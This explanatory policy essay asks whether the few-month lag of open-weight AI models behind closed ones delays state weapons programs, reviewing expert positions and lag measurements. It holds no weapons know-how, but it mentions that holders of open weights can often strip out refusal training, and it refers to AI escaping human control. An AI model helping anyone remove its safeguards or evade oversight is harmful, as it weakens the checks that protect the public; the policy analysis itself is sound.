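# What a months-long lead of closed over open AI models is worth against state weapons programs

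## Open and closed models, state weapons programs, and the question of delay

Some companies publish their large AI models as files that anyone can download (open models). Others keep the files and let customers use the models over the internet (closed models). For several years, the best open models have been some months behind the best closed ones. Part of the case for restricting the publication of AI models is that this lag delays access to a dangerous tool for governments seeking biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Such governments have worked on these weapons for years, and often for decades. The value of the delay depends at least as much on facts about weapons programs as on facts about AI.

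### What publication gives away

A model's weights are the numbers, usually many billions, that training adjusts until the model produces useful answers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Prominent examples include Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM and the DeepSeek models, all from China. Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also published weights. People can use a closed model only through a service run by the developer or a partner, which can monitor their use and ban them. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's flagship models are closed.

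The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes seven levels of access to AI models, four of which are closed in the sense that the developer keeps the weights. At the lowest level, nobody outside the company can use the model. The next three levels are chat applications, interfaces through which other software can send requests, and interfaces that also let customers train the model further on their own examples. The remaining three levels make the weights public and differ in what is released with them.

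People often call all of these releases "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that the term traditionally means the code and data are released too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The data matter for rebuilding a model from scratch, but the weights are enough to use and adapt one, so a weapons laboratory would hardly miss that account.

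Publishing a model's weights also cannot be undone. A website that hosts models, such as Hugging Face, can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real barrier to many casual misusers. It does not stop a determined one, because copies may already exist on other sites or private disks. Nor can the developer correct a fault for every user at once, as the developer of a closed model can. They can only publish a new version and hope that people switch to it.

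Developers can monitor how people use a closed model because requests run on computers that they or their partners control, but they cannot monitor an open model that someone runs elsewhere. When Anthropic found in 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", it banned the accounts and reported them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes that discovery partly to the model being closed.

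Users can run an open-weight model wherever they choose. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, downloaded the Chinese model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, without sending any requests to Z.ai's service. A government developing weapons could do the same, and the developer would have no record of what it asked.

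According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access and withdraw the model. Training to refuse harmful requests remains in the published model, but AISI notes that people who hold the weights can often reverse it easily. The licence also still applies, but it probably would not restrain a government that is already breaking a treaty. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese military users worked with Meta's models although Meta's licence terms prohibited it.

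AISI lists among the benefits of open weights that an organisation can run a model privately, without sending data back to the provider, and can rely on it because the provider cannot change or discontinue it. These properties might appeal to a hospital, but also to a ministry hiding a weapons laboratory. Open weights therefore suit a secret state program more naturally than a foreign company's service does, even where the service is better.

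### What a state weapons program is

A state weapons program is a government's effort to develop, produce and field biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention ban biological and chemical weapons for all their members, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons. A government that starts a program today will therefore usually hide it, often inside a civilian institution.

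A state weapons program has five broad stages. First, political leaders decide they want the weapon, fund it and assign the job. Research then establishes, at laboratory scale, whether the weapon can work and how. Production moves from laboratory to military quantities, which requires plants, suppliers, trained operators and quality control. In weaponisation, engineers turn the product into a device that survives storage and transport and works when a soldier uses it. Fielding gives the device to armed forces, who must store it, maintain it, train with it and plan for its use. Governments do not always follow this sequence. One in a hurry may build a plant before research has settled what the plant should do, and another may stop after research and keep the later stages as an option. Programs have commonly taken from several years to several decades.

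An AI model could conceivably help at every stage, though it is easier to see how it would speed up a literature review than the construction of a factory. A program's bottleneck is the input or stage that sets its pace, so speeding up anything else does not make the program finish sooner. Suppose a program needs two years of design work and five years to build a plant, and nothing else holds it up. If the two proceed side by side, an AI tool that halves the design time saves a year of designers' salaries, but the weapon arrives on the same day. If construction cannot start until the design is complete, the same tool brings the weapon forward by a year.

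Most public discussion of AI and weapons of mass destruction concerns terrorists, and its conclusions may not apply to states. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that released nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995, was exceptionally rich and well staffed for a non-state group, but the American effort to build the atomic bomb employed more than 100,000 people at its height. A state pays its scientists from a budget, can train more of them, and can buy what they need through its ministries or companies it sets up, while a terrorist group usually has to rely on the people who have joined it.

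Plotters have to hide from the police of the country they live in, while a government controls its own police and worries about foreign intelligence services and international inspectors. A government can therefore be more patient. Japanese police raided Aum's premises two days after the subway attack, which ended its weapons work, but a state program can survive an exposed supplier, a failed test or the death of its chief scientist, and resume under the next budget. Four months is a sixth of a two-year plot and about two per cent of a fifteen-year program. These fractions prove little by themselves, since a government that expects a war or an inspection soon may care very much about four months, but they do show why a delay that could ruin a plot might have almost no effect on a state program.

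A military also generally wants a weapon it can store, command and rely on, whereas a terrorist group may need only one that works once, and poorly. Meeting the military's requirements adds work in the later stages, where a model's advice is less relevant to what takes time.

Uplift is the standard term for what an actor can do with an AI model beyond what it could do without it, so it depends on the actor as well as the model. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to make biological weapons. A state's experienced specialists may learn little from the same model, which would make its uplift smaller. But they also have the laboratories to act on a good suggestion and the training to recognise a bad one, which novices lack. Which effect is larger is an empirical question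 that tests on novices cannot settle.

### The lag and the capability gap

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given level of capability and an open-weight model reaching the same level. The capability gap is the difference in capability between the best closed and the best open-weight model on a given date. Writers often use "gap" for both, which causes confusion because the two don't always change together.

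Imagine a test on which the best closed model improves by one point a month, while open-weight models follow the same path four months later. The lag is four months and the gap is four points. Now let progress speed up to two points a month, with open-weight models still four months behind. Once the faster pace has lasted four months, the gap is eight points. It has doubled, although nobody has fallen any further behind in time. In symbols, if C(t) is the best closed score in month t and the lag is L months, then

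gap(t) = C(t) − C(t − L).

If open models trail closed ones by L months, the capability gap between them is whatever the closed models gained in the last L months. For a fixed L, the gap widens when progress accelerates and disappears if progress stops.

Figures from Mozilla give the example some flesh. Its analysts estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from data on the length of the tasks that models can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need. The length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, so over one lag it grew by a factor of 1.74. When closed models manage one-hour tasks, open-weight models on this reckoning manage tasks of about 34 minutes, a difference of 26 minutes. When closed models reach twelve hours, open-weight ones are at just under seven, and the difference is about five hours. (The constant lag is a simplification here: Mozilla's estimate has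 the open models doubling faster, every 3.9 months.)

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports the lag in time and the gap in capability separately. Between January and May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and an average gap of eight points on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. In late 2026, the lag is about three months on the general index used in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), and six to seven months for cyber capabilities in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

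Even a single index can yield more than one lag. The best open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a closed model that had come out 64 days before Kimi's weights did. By 3 December the figure had risen to 93 days, only because another month had passed without a better open-weight model. A government that wanted that level of capability had to wait 64 days for it. The 93-day figure measures how dated its best available model had become by December.

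The same comparison shows what the government lacks in the meantime. On 3 December the best closed model scored 368 and Kimi scored 337. A state limited to open weights therefore had everything Kimi could do and lacked only the closed model's additional capability, though discussions of the lag sometimes treat it as withholding AI assistance altogether. That additional capability may matter a lot or very little to a weapons program, depending on whether an important task is beyond Kimi but within the closed model's ability. The 31-point difference in index scores can't show whether such a task exists.

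### The question in three parts

How much a lag of months is worth against a state weapons program comes down to three questions.

1. How much later does the state get a given capability because it has to wait for open weights?
2. How much does that lateness delay its program?
3. What does it cost to keep the lag?

A state's wait for a comparable model can be shorter than the lag between closed and open models, because the state might buy access through an intermediary, train its own model, or steal one. (Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025.) The delay to its weapons program can be much shorter than the wait. A tool that arrives four months late does not delay a program if the bottleneck is something the tool does not affect. Multiplying a large estimate of uplift by the measured lag ignores both differences.

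A lag can also give defenders time to prepare. AISI values it for this reason in the case of cyberattacks, where defenders with access to the best closed models can use the time. Whether a lag would similarly help against biological, chemical or nuclear weapons depends on what defenders could get done in a few months, but it could help even if it didn't delay the weapons program.

A policy's drawbacks depend on whether it aims to preserve the existing lag or lengthen it. The existing lag arose while developers were largely free to publish what they liked, because the companies that keep their weights private have been reaching each new level first. Lengthening the lag would mean restricting open releases, so that a capability that would have become public after four months does so after ten, or never.

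Such a restriction should be credited only with the additional six months, since the state would have waited the first four anyway. It also has to bind whoever would otherwise publish next. At the end of 2026 that may well be a Chinese company, because the open-weight model Raschka identifies as leading comes from Moonshot, and the best American one was about three months further behind. The restriction would also sacrifice the legitimate uses of open models. In a public letter in July 2026, more than 70 companies cited those uses as their reason for asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights, CBS News reported.

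Even preserving the lag may take deliberate action. On AISI's cyber tests, the lag fell from between six and ten months through most of 2025 to between four and seven months in mid-2026. If a four-month lag would shrink to two months without intervention, a measure that holds it at four gains two months. Better protection of closed weights against theft keeps a state from skipping the wait for an open model, but it doesn't change when the next open model is released.

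## Three views of what the lag is worth

Most of the arguments that bear on the lag's value come from writing about other questions, such as whether new biology will set off an arms race, who should have access to Anthropic's models, and how to prepare for terrorists with AI. Applied to state weapons programs, these arguments support three positions. The first is that the lag is worth little because a state can wait. The second is that the lag deserves protection because it keeps powerful tools from governments that would misuse them. The third is that the lag's value depends on what defenders do with the time. Almost all of this writing concerns biological weapons, and parts of it don't apply to chemical or nuclear ones.

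### A state can wait

The most developed case that the lag is unimportant comes from Glenn Cross and Seth Carus, who have published research on past biological weapons programs. In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), they see little reason to expect advances in biology and AI to push more states into such programs. They count about two dozen countries that have run an organised program since 1900, with at most ten active at once, in the late 1970s. In April 2025 the US government attributed offensive programs to Russia and North Korea, judged that Iran still intended to do such research, and had concerns about some of China's activities. Even if all four count, the total is less than half the peak. Biology has changed enormously since the 1970s, so if better technology were what made governments want these weapons, the number should have gone up.

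That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of known programs can fall when governments get better at hiding them as well as when fewer exist. Cross and Carus themselves stress how badly intelligence services have judged foreign programs. Near the end of the Cold War, American agencies grossly underestimated the Soviet program, although it employed tens of thousands of people.

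Cross and Carus's explanation doesn't depend on an exact count, however. They think governments have mostly stayed away from biological weapons because they are not much use in war. Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War are the only large-scale use, and most programs had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Several began because an influential scientist pressed for them with only a vague idea of how an army would use the weapons. Cross and Carus think this lack of usefulness matters more than the moral taboo, since governments readily renounce a weapon they don't want. They reject what they call technological determinism, the belief that technology drives governments to adopt a weapon regardless of their politics, budgets and institutions.

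Cross and Carus do not discuss open-weight models or the lag, so what follows extends their argument. A government that doesn't want a biological weapon loses nothing by waiting for a better AI model, and one that does may be held back by testing rather than by a lack of advice. Cross and Carus quote University of Cambridge researchers who think AI could well help with design but point out that a program still has to test its designs repeatedly in the real world, which they call "a significant pinch point". If testing is the bottleneck, design help that arrives some months late may not delay the weapon at all.

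The states of most concern may not need an AI model to make biological weapons. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a March 2026 workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Participants thought it almost certain that Russia, China, North Korea and Iran could all make biological weapons already. If they are right, an open-weight model would improve a capability these states have, which matters less than giving them a new one. However, the participants drew on published US assessments, and some were sceptical of these because so little public information corroborates them.

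A patient state may not even need to wait for open weights, because it may have other ways to get a comparable model. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only those who lack such routes. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American research organisation, is similarly doubtful about controls on models alone. In an interview RAND published in October 2026, she said that safeguards might stop a lone actor but "won't slow down a sophisticated state with a bioweapons program". She was talking about safeguards rather than a lag, but both work by withholding a model's help.

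This position is weakest if AI changes how useful the weapon is. Cross and Carus accept that governments may want biological agents for assassination, sabotage or covert attacks on crops and livestock. A secret service planning one small operation can skip much of the work of mass production and fielding, so research makes up a larger share of the effort. A few months earlier, Cross took a graver view of China in an article with Al Mauroni. *Biosecurity 2026*, an annotated bibliography for the Livermore workshop (Graham, Keay and colleagues, 2026), reports that the two argued that biotechnology and AI enable Beijing to develop more tailored weapons suited to a regional war, although open sources do not prove that it has an active program.

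If AI makes the weapon more useful, more governments may want it, even on Cross and Carus's account of why governments seek it. The lag would then delay the decision to start, and so the whole program, by up to the length of the lag. That is a longer delay than it could cause in a program already under way with a bottleneck elsewhere, but it is still only months.

Much of the argument also fails for nuclear weapons. According to Cross and Carus, nuclear weapons deter openly and confer prestige, while a government has to hide its biological weapons and so gets neither benefit. Many governments have wanted nuclear weapons, and the obstacle was often material. In an essay on extraordinary government intervention in AI, the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that efforts to stop nuclear proliferation have been somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical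 bottleneck. Since a language model can't supply uranium, the lag may be worth little against a nuclear program too, but because of enrichment rather than lack of interest. Chemical weapons are a mixed case. Armies have used them on a large scale several times, so it is hard to claim that states see no use for them. The position has to rest on the time it takes to build plants and produce military quantities.

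### Keep the tool away from them

Andrew Weber draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs at the Pentagon under President Obama and is now a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks. In September 2026 he reviewed Anthropic's report on scientists who had used Claude for suspect biological research. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes him as saying that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons, which "makes it imperative that we deny their researchers access to these extraordinarily capable models". He would let only trusted researchers use AI tools this capable in biology.

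There is a good argument for this view, although Weber's quoted remarks do not spell it out. If a state program mainly lacks scientific insight, a model that can supply it is worth more to the state than to a terrorist group, which lacks much else. The programs that Cross and Carus studied can't settle the matter, because none of them had such a model. Volz reports that in Anthropic's tests last year, its older models could not meaningfully assist dangerous biological research, whereas its current models are better able to complete complex scientific work. If models are only now becoming useful to experts, even a careful study of earlier programs may underestimate how much models could help the next one.

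Weber was commenting on a closed model and did not mention open weights in the remarks Volz quotes, but how long his policy would work depends on them. A company can restrict its own service to trusted researchers, but nobody can restrict access to an equally capable open-weight model once it is released. For any given level of capability, the policy therefore works only until open-weight models catch up, which currently takes months. Anyone who thinks it imperative to deny the models to untrusted researchers has reason to want a much longer lag, or no open releases above some level of capability.

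He also states his premise with more certainty than the published evidence supports. According to Cross and Carus's summary of its April 2025 report, the US government attributes offensive programs to Russia and North Korea but only activities of concern to China. Anthropic could not tell whether the research it had blocked was malicious.

Those accounts suggest that the lag has a benefit besides delay. While the most capable models are closed, a state's scientists have to use them on someone else's computers, where their requests may be seen. Anthropic, for example, could see that one project was intended for a military research institute. A state program therefore has to choose between doing without the strongest model and risking exposure. A foreign government might value the resulting intelligence even if the lag didn't delay the weapon.

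Anthropic's position is less restrictive than Weber's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published it in July 2026, days after the industry letter defending open weights, which Anthropic had not signed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that by then the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models at a fraction of their cost, and the Trump administration had weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

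Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for lasting military superiority or repression. He thinks whether developers publish the weights is irrelevant to this threat, because the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese developer trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security ministry. His secondary worry is that people will misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he thinks open weights may carry a higher risk of this than closed ones.

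The first worry is about states using AI as a source of military power in general, and the second is about biological attacks by unspecified "bad actors". Neither is quite about a state biological weapons program, so applying his position to a state's weapons scientists means combining the two, which is a natural extension.

Amodei proposes three measures that would affect the lag differently. He wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, which would slow the training of Chinese models, including those whose developers later publish the weights. He also wants action against industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. He says distillation can bring the best Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones, so stopping it might lengthen the lag. Finally, he wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently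 capable models, open and closed.

Tests would affect the lag only if developers withheld the models that failed, and Amodei does not say what should happen to an open-weight model found to be dangerous. He says testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective, and thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-assisted biological weapons. Current practice falls far short of this. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all the standards the paper proposes, and most met none.

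Amodei's strongest argument for caution is that biology may favour the attacker. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone weaponise a dangerous virus quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case, for which his example is Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop and deliver Covid-19 vaccines. He says tests should establish whether this is so, but if he is right, the existing lag is too short to prepare a defence. If a defence takes three years, a four-month lag covers a ninth of the time needed. The asymmetry is a good reason to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation for years, but a much weaker reason to preserve an extra month or two of lag.

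### Use the time

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, doubts that anyone can keep a capability out of circulation for years. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she distinguishes two possible policy targets. A frontier target concerns the best models at any time, such as how many companies or countries can train them. These models need ever more computing power, so the number of developers to watch stays small. A fixed-capability target concerns one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Once somebody has reached that level, the cost of reaching it again falls rapidly. According to Toner, something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

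She illustrates the difficulty by imagining that a bomb required less uranium each year, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants and end by watching everyone with a large plot of land. Control would become more invasive and less effective every year, and Toner thinks the same would happen to a policy of keeping dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely.

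She proposes instead to treat the time between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", in which society prepares for what bad actors will soon be able to do. The buffer can be longer than the lag, because it begins when people can clearly foresee a capability, which may be before any model has it. If F is the date of a clear forecast, C the date when a closed model reaches the capability and O the date when an open-weight model does, then

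buffer = O − F = (C − F) + (O − C).

The last term is the lag. If the lag is four months and a forecast is made a year before the closed model arrives, defenders have sixteen months before open models catch up. Toner therefore recommends lengthening the buffer through better forecasting and limited efforts to delay wide availability. She thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices create known pathogens, because developers had seen the ability coming in their own tests. She also calls the present pattern, in which open models follow closed ones after months or years, valuable in itself. She wants to keep the lag, but would judge it by what people do before it ends.

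Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made a related case a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argued that limiting access to advanced models becomes less feasible as more developers can build them, and that such limits block beneficial uses along with harmful ones. They urged governments to also work on reducing the harm a capability causes at a given level of availability.

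Toner had terrorists and other bad actors in mind, not state programs. A state can afford powerful hardware, so it doesn't have to wait until a model runs on a gaming chip. The buffer against a state therefore ends, at the latest, on the day the weights become available. Some defences also work less well against a state. Toner's examples, which she offers only as a non-expert's sketch, include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broadly effective medicines, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease surveillance. Screening may stop a small group that has to buy from a commercial supplier, but a government can set up its own supply. The other three help no matter who caused the outbreak.

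Guerra's team recommends adding obstacles along the entire pathway to an attack. In the RAND interview, she describes four kinds of defence: managing access to information, keeping necessary materials from bad actors, detecting misuse early, and responding to an attack and attributing it quickly enough to deter the next one. She says model safeguards would not slow a sophisticated state, but early detection and attribution "might". Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that her team presents public health preparedness as a deterrent as well as a response to outbreaks.

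The mechanism fits well with Cross and Carus's view that the remaining attraction of biological weapons is the difficulty of proving who used them. Fast attribution would remove that attraction, and good medicines and surveillance would make an attack less likely to achieve anything. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, calls a similar idea "deterrence by resilience", meaning measures that reduce an adversary's confidence that biological misuse will succeed, spread or bring a strategic advantage. On this view, a few months of lag could be useful against a state program without delaying it, because the state would have less reason to use the weapon once it was finished. A government that foresees this may decide not to build one.

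Scott Alexander also values the lag as warning time, though mainly against AI escaping human control. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, he puts the lag at about six months and expects it to stay there. He argues that if open-weight AI threatened to escape, well-behaved closed models would have six months to warn people and help them prepare. He is content to wait on misuse by criminals and terrorists, because he thinks the public hates to pay for preparation but reacts forcefully after the "first foreshock" of a disaster. He expects AI to make a biological attack twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attacks should be small, and governments would then clamp down. He concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a small one might not come first.

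This reasoning does not extend to states. A government can improve a weapon for years without using it, so there may be no small attack to serve as a warning. Alexander would act early only where waiting for a smaller attack would be too late. His examples are a superintelligent AI and Japan before Pearl Harbor, both adversaries that hide their intentions until they are ready to strike. A secret weapons program is more like Japan before Pearl Harbor than like the bioterrorists whose incompetence reassures him. By his own test, preparing in advance for a state program could be worth the political drawbacks.

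### Where they disagree

Some of the disagreement is about aims. Weber wants to slow a program, while Guerra wants to make the weapons it produces less worth having, and both could be right. The rest is about how long the lag is, how much of a program AI can speed up, what other sources of help the state has, how the time is used, and what is given up to maintain the lag.

The size of the lag matters least to someone who thinks a state can wait. If the bottleneck is a testing program that lasts years, three months and twelve are both short. For Toner, the difference could decide whether a defence is ready. The figures in these arguments don't all measure the same thing. Alexander's six months is the lag between closed and open-weight models in general. Amodei's "few months" is the lag between American and Chinese frontier models, whether or not anyone publishes their weights. Guerra says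 that the open-weight models her team tested for biosecurity risks had capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, which describes a small capability gap and gives no length of time. The lag could also shrink without any new release. Toner warns that somebody could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much more capable, at least as hackers.

How much of a program AI can speed up depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to pass on in writing. Cross and Carus regard it as a likely obstacle to misuse. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think this obstacle has been exaggerated, because much of what people call tacit knowledge breaks down into separate tasks that a model may be able to explain. In 2025, Cross and Carus knew of no public test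 in which anyone had tried to apply a model's advice in practice. The dispute is mainly about people with little experience. A state's specialists already have much of this knowledge, so for a state it matters more whether the model can do original research and whether a lack of research is what is holding the program back. Guerra told Axios in August 2026 that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". If so, most of whatever value the lag has is still to come.

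Weber lists Russia, China and North Korea together, but other sources matter more to some states than to others. Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models, so China could have a model before its developer publishes it, or one that is never published, as in Amodei's example. The published lag is then the longest China would have to wait. North Korea has no comparable industry and may depend far more on what others release or what it can steal. Restricting open weights could therefore delay North Korea without changing China's access.

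A practical objection to the third position is that the lag is worth nothing if defenders waste it. Participants at the Livermore workshop thought that the technologies for a strong defence were now largely available. But Buchanan and colleagues also record that the United States had stood down several biosecurity institutions, including the White House office that coordinated the work, and that many experts considered the country more vulnerable than ever. In August 2025, as Graham and colleagues note, the US health department ended 22 investments in mRNA vaccine development, the technology behind some of the fastest Covid-19 vaccines. These decisions do not refute Toner, who argues for what governments ought to do, but they do mean that nobody can assume an extra month of lag will produce a month of preparation.

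The burden of preserving the lag is disputed because the three views involve different policies. Keeping the current pattern requires little, while lengthening the lag requires more, and some proposals would impose a burden without achieving anything. Amodei places a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models in this last group, because it would shield American developers from competition but people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Guerra favours managed access over blanket prohibitions, with the most hazardous biological data and tools reserved for legitimate scientists. That is easier to arrange for a database or a hosted service than for a file that anyone can copy. Enforcement could also be demanding. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of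 diplomacy and even military confrontation to control a material far harder to copy than a model.

Restricting open releases may also set back safety research. Outside researchers can examine and retrain a model if they have its weights, which helps them study how AI systems might escape human control. Someone who expects loss of control to kill more people than AI-assisted weapons could accept that open releases will lead to deaths and still oppose restricting them. This argument is much weaker if companies give outside researchers good access to closed models, since the same research could then go ahead without anyone publishing the weights.

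## How long the lag is and how it is measured

Most estimates published since late 2025 put the lag at about two to eight months. Much of the spread comes from differences in how researchers measure the lag, though open-weight models also trail further in some subjects than in others.

### Counting back from an open model

The simplest method takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first date on which a closed model scored at least as high. If the open model came out on day D with score S, and T(S) is the day a closed model first reached S, then

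lag = D − T(S).

Epoch AI's table of ECI scores from May 2026 gives two examples of the lag. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 came out on 7 April 2026 and scored 149.9. The first closed model at that level was OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025 and scored 150.0, so the lag is eight months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, above GPT-5's score. The first closed model to pass Kimi K2.6's score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5, so the lag is five months.

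The three months that open-weight developers appeared to gain on closed ones in thirteen days are an artifact of the method. GPT-5's 150.0 remained the best closed score from August to November, so the lag is measured from August for an open model scoring just below 150 and from November for one scoring just above it. GLM-5.1 fell short of GPT-5 by 0.06 of a point. If it had scored a tenth of a point more, the method would have given it a lag of less than five months. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GLM-5.1 runs from 147.6 to 157.1, so a difference that small is not meaningful, and a lag calculated from a single model can easily be wrong by a few months.

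Epoch AI's own average for January to May 2026 is four months, which is shorter than either case mainly because Epoch AI treats near-ties differently. For each day in the period, it takes the best open-weight model then available and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It tests for significance by recalculating the index many times on randomly redrawn sets of benchmark results, and counts the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.

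GLM-5.1 is almost exactly level with GPT-5, so under Epoch AI's rule it would almost certainly count as having caught up. The count then starts from the last day GPT-5 was still the best closed model, in mid-November, rather than from GPT-5's release, which makes the lag under five months instead of eight. Under a stricter rule that requires the open model to score higher, Epoch AI's average lag rises from four months to six.

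The stricter figure is closer to how long a government has to wait. A government that wanted a model as good as GPT-5 began waiting in August, and GPT-5 remaining the best closed model until November did not shorten that wait. The 5% rule also favors open-weight models, since it counts them as equal unless there is strong evidence that they are worse. But the same government might have been satisfied after less than six months with Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2 in late January.

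Epoch AI's average capability gap of eight points, with a 90% range from seven to eleven, is another reason to think four months is on the low side. If the lag had been four months, closed models should have gained about eight points every four months, but the best closed score rose only about five between mid-December and late April. The two averages are inconsistent because Epoch AI counts a near-tie as catching up when it measures the lag in time, but not when it measures the gap in points.

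### The published estimates

The lag was much longer when the first capable chatbots appeared. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that open-weight models had taken about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of early 2023. By mid-2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B had matched the best closed model on Epoch AI's index, and it stayed level until OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September. The lag averaged 3.5 months, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.3, across all the score levels that open models had reached between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch AI's headline figure is three months.

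Its later figure of four months is not good evidence that open models have since fallen further behind, because the two averages use different methods and four months is well within the earlier range. The earlier average also leaves out any level that open models had not yet reached by October 2025, and the lags for those levels may have been among the longest.

Other tests from the same years give longer lags. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, and found that eleven months after OpenAI released o1-preview, no open-weight model had matched its advance. On Epoch AI's index, by contrast, DeepSeek's R1 was within a point of o1 by May 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) independently applies the simple counting-back method to the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On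 that index, the lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024 and had fallen to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026.

Credible measures of a single model's lag can differ enough to support a claim that the lag is short or that it is long. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, the smallest lag yaroslavvb recorded, and five months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks. CAISI put it about eight months behind on its own overall measure, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

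| Source and date | Subject | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General (ECI) | Average over score levels, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | General | Review of published evidence | Less than 1 year |
| Mozilla, 2026 | Length of tasks | Trend for open against trend for closed models | 4.4 months |
| Digital Watch on CAISI, 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April | About 8 months |
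| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General (ECI) | Daily average since January 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General (Artificial Analysis) | GLM-5.2 and the first closed model with its score | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against earlier closed models | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 in 2025) |
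| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 on a cyber version of the ECI | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the first closed model with its score | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December |

The lag depends on the type of task as well as the subject. AISI's four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, on which GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026 at every level of difficulty. Its seven-month figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as a model from November 2025. AISI treats this longer test as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalls because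 it lacks hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going. If open models do lag more on long tasks, the lag in research that takes months could be longer than the general indices suggest.

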